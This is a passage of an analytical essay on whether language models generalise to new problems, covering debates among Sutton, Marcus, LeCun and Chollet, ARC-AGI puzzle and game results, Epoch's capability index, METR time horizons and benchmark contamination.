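Sutton objects to imitation itself. In *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 interview with Patel, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He said that predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say.

His alternative is an agent that acts, observes the result and keeps learning throughout its life. A central part is temporal-difference learning, which he helped to invent. The agent estimates the value V of each situation s, meaning the reward it expects from there on. After an action leads to a new situation s′ with immediate reward r, it updates the estimate:

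V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + V(s′) − V(s))

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.60. The reward comes only when the game ends, so r is 0 and the difference is 0.10. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the value of the earlier position rises to 0.51, and the program becomes more likely to repeat the capture. The program can therefore learn before the game ends, whereas the basic method for training reasoning models has to wait for the final outcome.

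The best result for this approach is AlphaZero, which David Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat Stockfish, then a leading chess program. Silver now wants to repeat this on a much larger scale at Ineffable Intelligence. The company had no established commercial product when he raised its funding, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was still assembling its leadership in September, with six new "cofounders".

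Patel replies to Sutton that imitation gives reinforcement learning a place to start. An untrained network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A pre-trained model that is right once in a hundred attempts would receive enough rewards to learn. Patel adds that language models trained this way have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they can evidently be given goals.

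Sutton answers that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but says it always has been in practice, because researchers get locked into it. AlphaZero supports him, since it surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from human games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises, holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If so, AlphaZero's method won't transfer easily to the real world. Learning there is also slow. Transformer notes that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, while a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

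Sutton is as critical of his own field as of language models for how they handle unfamiliar problems. He told Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", and said that no current method reliably makes a network generalise well. Training on something new often destroys what a network knew before. He now says this forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few little-used units. The published experiments mainly showed that the resets keep a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from remembering old ones.

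### Variables and rules

Marcus wants systems to have explicit variables. With variables, the rule "if x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" holds for any names, including ones the system has never encountered. His 1998 network lacked this ability to generalize and failed to copy a final 1. In the Alice riddle, a program that returns M + 1, where M is the number of Alice's sisters, is right for any M.

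Symbolic methods still need a correct program. A model that fails to count Alice would write one that returns M instead of M + 1, which is wrong for every number. The car-wash question is harder for these methods because the text doesn't state the crucial fact that the car has to be there. Older symbolic systems had the same problem. Transformer recounts that in the 1970s researchers turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

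AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, is a good example of a hybrid. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a geometry problem's assumptions. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point or line, and the engine tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 14.

Defenders of language models reply that current models are already hybrids, since they write and run code and produce proofs that a program can check. Marcus agrees and considers this a victory for his view. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that much of the recent improvement came from running code, and that leading researchers had dismissed such hybrids for years. But he thinks a code tool is not enough, and that systems also need explicit, lasting models of the things they reason about.

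His answer is fair by that definition, but it makes the hybrid proposal much less of an alternative to language models. If a language model that writes a Python loop is a neurosymbolic system, then language models were a starting point for one. The symbolic part may not be essential in mathematics. DeepMind's systems used formal proofs to reach a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, but a year later its language model reached gold with proofs in ordinary English.

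Some newer companies want more than a code tool. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs compares a language model to a dense net that always has small holes, and wants to add a graph of concepts that can change after training. His company says its system invented a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers.

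### Comparisons at equal data and compute

None of these proposals has yet been shown to beat language models on altered or unfamiliar problems when both have the same data and computation. V-JEPA 2 did well in unfamiliar labs, but the models it was compared with, Octo and Cosmos, had trained on different data. Assran and colleagues say that their comparisons with other video and image encoders are not like for like.

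The closest thing to a fair test comes from work on VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion weights that LeCun and colleagues published in December 2025. In one experiment, they compared it with a conventional model that had the same vision encoder and training data. VL-JEPA learned to predict the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, while the other model predicted its tokens. VL-JEPA did better with half as many trainable weights. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that an earlier JEPA for still images also needed much less computation than methods that reconstruct missing pixels. Both results favour LeCun's training method, but they concern recognising and describing images and video, so they don't show whether a JEPA would notice a changed detail in a familiar problem, such as the cowboy leaving on Monday.

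Equal data is hard to define for Sutton's agents because an agent chooses what it will experience. Researchers could instead hold the number of actions and the amount of computation constant.

The taxi task would suit such a test. Researchers could train a next-token model, a JEPA and a hybrid on the same journeys with the same amount of computation, then force detours. A hybrid that stored the streets as an explicit graph would probably win easily. But its designers would have built in the knowledge that a city is a graph, and Sutton expects methods that rely on built-in human knowledge to lose in the long run. To support Marcus's case for general intelligence, the hybrid would have to learn, without being given it, that a graph was the right structure.

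## Scores on problems built to be new

A designer who builds a system with the knowledge that a city is a graph has already solved part of the problem. François Chollet tried to prevent this kind of help in the ARC puzzles by giving each one its own rule.

The puzzles grew out of a definition of intelligence in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, still uses it. It defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what a system starts with, experience is the practice it has had, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test lies from that practice. If Sutskever's two programming students are equally good, the one who practised for only 100 hours is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence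 of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice.

### Working out a grid task

The original coloured-grid puzzles of 2019 are now called ARC-AGI-1. Suppose the first example input in one puzzle has a blue square outline around one black cell, and that cell is red in the output. The rule might be to colour the middle of the grid, or to fill the shape. The second input has a blue rectangle around six black cells and a blue U that is open at the top. In the output, all six cells are red but the U is unchanged, so the rule must be to fill every region that blue cells completely enclose. If the test input has four blue outlines and two have gaps, the solver should fill only the other two. The solver gets two attempts to produce a grid with every cell correct.

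The task requires only knowing inside from outside, which small children do. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each task. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first version and 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two testers solved each task. The average person scored 60%, according to The Decoder.

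### How the grid scores rose

In 2020 the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the record on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% at a low-cost setting and above 85% at an expensive one, according to Data Phoenix.

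Scores dropped when ARC-AGI-2 came out, with o3 at about 4%. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a verified 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified 90.4% for that model in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Scale explains little of this jump in scores. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models with only pre-training still did poorly in March 2026, even on the first version. The jump came with reasoning models, which fits better with blaming the training method than with blaming the transformer.

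Search at test time also raised scores. The company Poetiq wrote a harness (the software around a model during a test) that repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution. This method suits ARC puzzles because a wrong rule usually fails to reproduce the example outputs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

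Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. ARC files store colours as numbers, and when the researchers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning correctly treated 3 as green although the prompt never mentioned colours or ARC. So the model had learned about ARC in training. That doesn't show how much it had trained on the puzzles themselves, since it could have learned the colour code from pages discussing them, and the researchers concede that they can't measure the effect on scores.

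### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one public game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this by clicking.

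The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions, and a level completed at that limit would still earn about 4%. The scores below 1% at launch therefore mean that the models failed to finish most levels, rather than finishing them slowly.

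The table gives scores on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
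| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | Not given |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not given |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | Not given |

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, so the autumn scores may not be comparable with 62.7%. The Standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize kept the old scores for the six models it had already tested because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. Part of the rise since March may come from the invitation to carry notes forward.

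### What the harness adds

In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester.

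ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps the comparison between companies fair, The Decoder reported. A common setup is the right choice for ranking models, but a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning and summarises long histories in much the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised the model's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". Oddly, low effort on the Standard harness scored only 17.5%, about half the score with no effort. Perhaps at low effort the model did some of its work in private reasoning, which the harness discarded, and so left itself fewer notes.

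Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The adapter gives the model its own earlier work and no information about the games, so "heavy prompt optimisation" describes it poorly.

Other harnesses do contain strategies for this kind of game. *Schema* (2026) has the model write a program that imitates the game, check it against what happens and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised the scores of four model configurations from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in another harness. *Schema* concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments. But public games are easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them first. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem with a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying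 human moves.

Hand-built harnesses can also fail to help on games they weren't designed for. In ARC Prize's early tests, researchers built harnesses around three games and then tried them on others. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one unseen game but left it at 0% on another.

### Does the score still measure novelty?

ARC Prize tried to keep the hidden games new. Designers compared pairs of games by checking whether one short program could solve both. The hidden games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, so copying a solution from the public set won't work.

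Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games with hidden rules, which would make the model better at exploring new ones. ARC Prize's policy is to discount systems that developers prepared for the test, but the organization can't inspect a closed model's training.

The score doesn't fully match Chollet's definition, because it counts only actions within a game, while a model's experience also includes everything in its training. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so it learned each game efficiently once it started. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice that took. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game (its total cost divided by 55 games), while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

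Smaller models' results suggest that high scores on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles may partly reflect practice. In the same results table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, more than twice Opus 4.5's record of a year earlier, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If the grid scores measured a general ability to handle new problems, one would expect these models to do better on ARC-AGI-3's games. But the games also require exploring and remembering, and these models may have played without an adapter.

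Some evidence of skill also comes from outside ARC. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because plenty of text exists about the first *Slay the Spire*.

### How ARC Prize and Chollet read the results

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and says one of its predictions was wrong. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve, but once a model works out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Greg Brockman suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize does not claim this, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

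Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that it made up for each game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle combat and moving patrols. These notes and programs look like the explicit world models that Marcus asks for, and a language model built them without a designer supplying the structure.

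It also conflicts with Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which describes a language model as a store of memorised programs that is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. The book argues that scaling had brought no progress on this. By January 2026 Chollet had partly changed his view. He and his colleagues at ARC Prize granted that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, but held that, unlike people's, it extends only as far as their knowledge of a field. They still wanted new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

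The hidden games were a fair test of that position because they require almost no knowledge. Near-perfect scores count against it unless the models had practised on similar games. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication, and its praise for "meaningful progress towards generalization" is more favourable than anything in the textbook.

### Unsolved mathematics

A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. The research institute Epoch AI has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the fixed budget and reportedly five over all attempts. These scores are low, but each solution is new mathematics.

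Problems listed as open have sometimes already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about. The problems that models do solve may also be the ones closest to known techniques, so a few successes are weak evidence that models can solve the rest.

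Companies' own claims are much larger. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which holds that in any network that no single cut link can split, a set of loops can cover every link exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI concedes that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and the Navier–Stokes result should count as a claim until outside mathematicians confirm it.

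Even a few confirmed proofs would refute the strongest version of the memorisation argument, that models can only return solutions they have seen. They would still be consistent with the milder view that models recombine familiar techniques, as human mathematicians often do.

### Hard new problems and easy altered ones

The contrast between language models proving new theorems and telling someone to walk to the car wash comes partly from comparing different models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the altered riddles and scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The models that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 came out after the riddle and car-wash experiments, so they may no longer have either weakness.

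But a model could become excellent at exploring unfamiliar problems and still get an altered riddle wrong, such as the one about the cowboy's horse. An altered riddle can mislead a model into repeating the original's answer from its training data. An unsolved conjecture has no such answer to repeat, and neither does a game that resembles nothing in the training data.

Mathematics and games also give feedback, since a failed proof step or a useless move can show a model that its first idea was wrong. A model that answers a riddle wrongly gets no such feedback unless it checks its own reading.

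ARC Prize's designers avoided games that look like existing ones, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show that a model resists misleading memories. A better test would be a game that looks exactly like Pac-Man, except that eating the dots is fatal. A person who knew the original would probably lose a life or two before changing tactics, and the number of lives a model lost could be compared with that.

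## How benchmark trends are used to argue for each side

Developers have since replaced many of the models that failed on altered riddles and puzzles. How much those failures still matter depends on whether rising benchmark scores mean the underlying weaknesses are shrinking.

Optimists point to how quickly models master tests that were meant to be hard. Epoch AI finds that the leading models all tend to score near the maximum on a benchmark within one to three years. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), researchers built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because models had passed 90% on popular ones such as MMLU. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the test. Optimists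 argue that since models have overcome one obstacle after another, the remaining failures are probably temporary.

Sceptics doubt that the scores measure general ability. Test questions leak into training data, and developers train models on similar tasks, so scores can rise much faster than the models' ability to do other tasks. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes developers as "essentially cramming for the exam".

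Both sides can be partly right, because a model may improve at everything but improve most at the kinds of questions that appear in tests.

### One scale from 41 benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to one of Epoch AI's overviews. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. In simplified form:

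expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score and the second adds only 10, so telling stronger models apart requires harder benchmarks.

The scale's units are arbitrary, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Old scores shift slightly whenever new results are added, because the program fits all the results together.

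Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Conventional models gained only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. An earlier Epoch analysis put the new rate at about 15 points a year but dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so the timing doesn't firmly establish the cause. But GPT-4.5, a very large conventional model, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below the reasoning model o1's score two months earlier. Much of the recent trend therefore seems to come from a change in training, which supports Sutskever's view that scale alone is not enough.

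The index showed no clear slowdown up to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167, compared with about 165 on the trend line. Short pauses have been poor predictors of later progress. The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but progress then accelerated. In the summer of 2026, no model released in the two months after Claude Fable 5 beat its score of 162.5, until Astra did.

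The index can't distinguish general ability from widespread training for tests. If developers prepared their models for most benchmarks, most scores would rise together, and this would count as higher capability on the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and runs some tests itself to reduce the problem. Its *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Qwen3-Max-Instruct may have been trained on that benchmark's questions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on how the scale is built. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady gains in usefulness.

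### Measuring ability by task length

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and mainly involve software, and takes an average of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve can be written as

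P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of leading models such as o3 at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. Poleg used METR's data file to calculate a doubling time of 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* estimates about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which would mean a tenfold increase every year.

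The two trends agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or about 130 days. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both trends are based on many of the same models.

In May 2026, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its time-horizon measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. It had added no later model by early September, so the measurements can't be used to tell whether the horizon kept growing after the spring.

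*How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend was fragile even before then. The suite has few long tasks, so solving one more can keep a new model on the trend line, and a company could train for the kinds of tasks that matter most. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. But this is only about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the long-term trend.

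The bigger limitation is that METR tests models on tasks with clear goals, where a program can score most of the results. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The human times also come from people who know little about the project and may need much longer than its regular staff.

### Five hours or two minutes

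On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine β:

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

The same curve gives the length of task that the model would complete 95% of the time:

t = 289 / 19^(1/0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

At 99% it would be about seven seconds. These last two figures are illustrations rather than measurements, because they come from extending the curve well beyond the two points. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

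An optimist can correctly say that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, while a sceptic can reply that, on the same curve, it appears dependable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Which figure matters depends on whether someone can easily check the work and try again.

When a model fails a task, running it again often won't help. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were partly specific to the task, much as GPT-4 failed on particular versions of the Alice riddle.

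The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If the 95% horizon also doubled every 129 days, it would take about two and a half years to grow from 1.9 minutes to 289. So although reliability is low today, it could be high fairly soon if the trend continues.

### Why a rising curve can't show its limit

Suppose the horizon currently doubles every four months but follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. When it reaches 16 hours, it will be only 1.6% below a curve that doubles forever. With a limit of 10,000 hours, the difference would be 0.16%. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect either difference. Yet two years later, the curve with the 1,000-hour limit would be about half as high as the unlimited one.

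One reason METR gives for not fitting an S-shaped curve is that small changes in the early data would produce very different limits. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence that no limit exists, and sceptics can't estimate a limit from the same data either.

A long trend may also combine several methods, each with its own limit. The index rose slowly with conventional models and faster once developers introduced reasoning models. If it keeps rising, that may be because developers find another improvement in time, which would fit the argument from past changes to the architecture. A straight line through the scores can't show whether they will find one.

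### New questions and faulty tests

The best way to check for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They wrote over a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals in difficulty, partly by comparing how often people solved them.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to the revised paper. Whole families of models, including Microsoft's Phi, did worse, which suggests that their training favoured the original test. Models that gave the original questions a higher probability also tended to drop more. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst affected could solve many of the new problems. So the sceptics were right that some scores were inflated, but most of the measured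 ability was real. These results don't show how models would handle hard perturbations, since the new problems still required the usual methods.

The case against SWE-bench Verified is stronger. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and runs tests on its repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The audit found that 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct repairs, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

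That makes 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every repair that followed only the bug report, a perfect programmer with no other information would score about 84%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June. The excess could come from remembered solutions, good guesses about a project's conventions, or correct repairs that a faulty test happened to accept. At this level, a higher score may reflect leakage as much as skill.

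The audit also weakens the sceptics' case, because some apparent failures of earlier models were caused by faulty tests, which can hide real progress. Leaked answers can also distort results by making models appear to improve when they haven't.

### Ahead on average, behind on trick questions

An average benchmark score can rise while a particular weakness remains. If 40 scores rise by ten points and one stays the same, the simple average still rises by about 9.8 points. Epoch's index may count such a weakness even less. It gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about the overall ranking, so a test that follows the general trend poorly would have little influence.

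This happens with SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions. The table compares some of SimpleBench's scores with Epoch's index, though the two may have used different reasoning settings.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | SimpleBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 41.4 |
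| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.5 | 22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.7 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 76.4 |

OpenAI's o3-mini was 15 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the index, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate, but it did no better on SimpleBench. The two strongest models in the table did well on both. General progress therefore seems to help with trick questions in the long run, but a particular new model may not be better at them.

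Learning from experience may be another weakness of this kind. In July 2026, a month after Claude Fable 5 set a record on the index, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. This fits Hassabis's and Sutskever's complaint that models don't keep learning after release.

### SimpleBench over two years

SimpleBench is probably the closest thing to a record of how robustness has changed. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and that every model answers each question five times. Random guessing would score about 17%, but GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, so the wrong options must have misled it.

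Philip, who created *Simple Bench*, wrote there in September 2024 that English-speaking people could score over 90% while leading models scored under 50%. The best score then rose from 41.7% for o1-preview to 62.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter that Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%.

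Models may have since passed the human score of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company, lists scores from 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but marks them as unverified. However, SimpleBench's own introduction ranks people above every model tested, including Claude Fable, the top model. That text may not have been updated since June.

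The human score is uncertain because it comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way. All the leading scores from June onwards fall within that range, so the safest reading is that the best models now do about as well as this small group.

This is good evidence against the view that models will always fail trick questions. But SimpleBench doesn't pair each question with an unaltered version, so it can't show whether the gap between familiar and altered problems has closed. Testing every new generation of models on Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, or Li and colleagues' pairs, would show whether it has.

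### What happens to a published failure

Language models are unlikely to keep failing a question once the failure attracts attention. People post the question with the right answer and an explanation, and these posts can end up in the next model's training data. Developers may also add the question to their own tests, or create thousands of similar problems for reinforcement learning.

When a model learns to solve a problem it used to fail, the improvement may be narrow or general. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model to solve the Alice riddle, but it still failed a closely related one. Practice on many kinds of problems with hidden requirements might instead teach a model to look for such requirements. The model would pass the published question in either case, so testing it on that question alone can't show which kind of improvement occurred.

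A researcher could test whether models have improved generally or only on published problems by writing 20 variants of a problem, publishing five and keeping the rest private. If later models solved only the published five, the improvement was narrow. The private variants would need replacing after a while, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

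Each side also relies on a skewed sample of published failures, since sceptics list the ones that remain and optimists list the ones that developers have fixed. A fair count would retest all the failures published in a given year at a later date.

### How past predictions turned out

Specific predictions that language models would fail at something have often proved wrong. In January 2022 LeCun argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind. His broader claim, that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, is still unresolved.

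Forecasters have also underestimated progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

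Progress was faster than even METR's original trend predicted. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every seven months would have given about six hours a year later, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

Broad predictions of success have been less accurate. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years, a period that ended in April 2026. At the end of 2025, the best result on SimpleBench was Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4%, below the average of nine people without special training.

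These examples are too few to rate either side's predictions reliably, but models have tended to pass particular tests sooner than people predicted, and some people have expected passing tests to amount to general intelligence sooner than it has. In 2022, Marcus made some predictions that go beyond conventional benchmarks, including that in 2029 AI would still be unable to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
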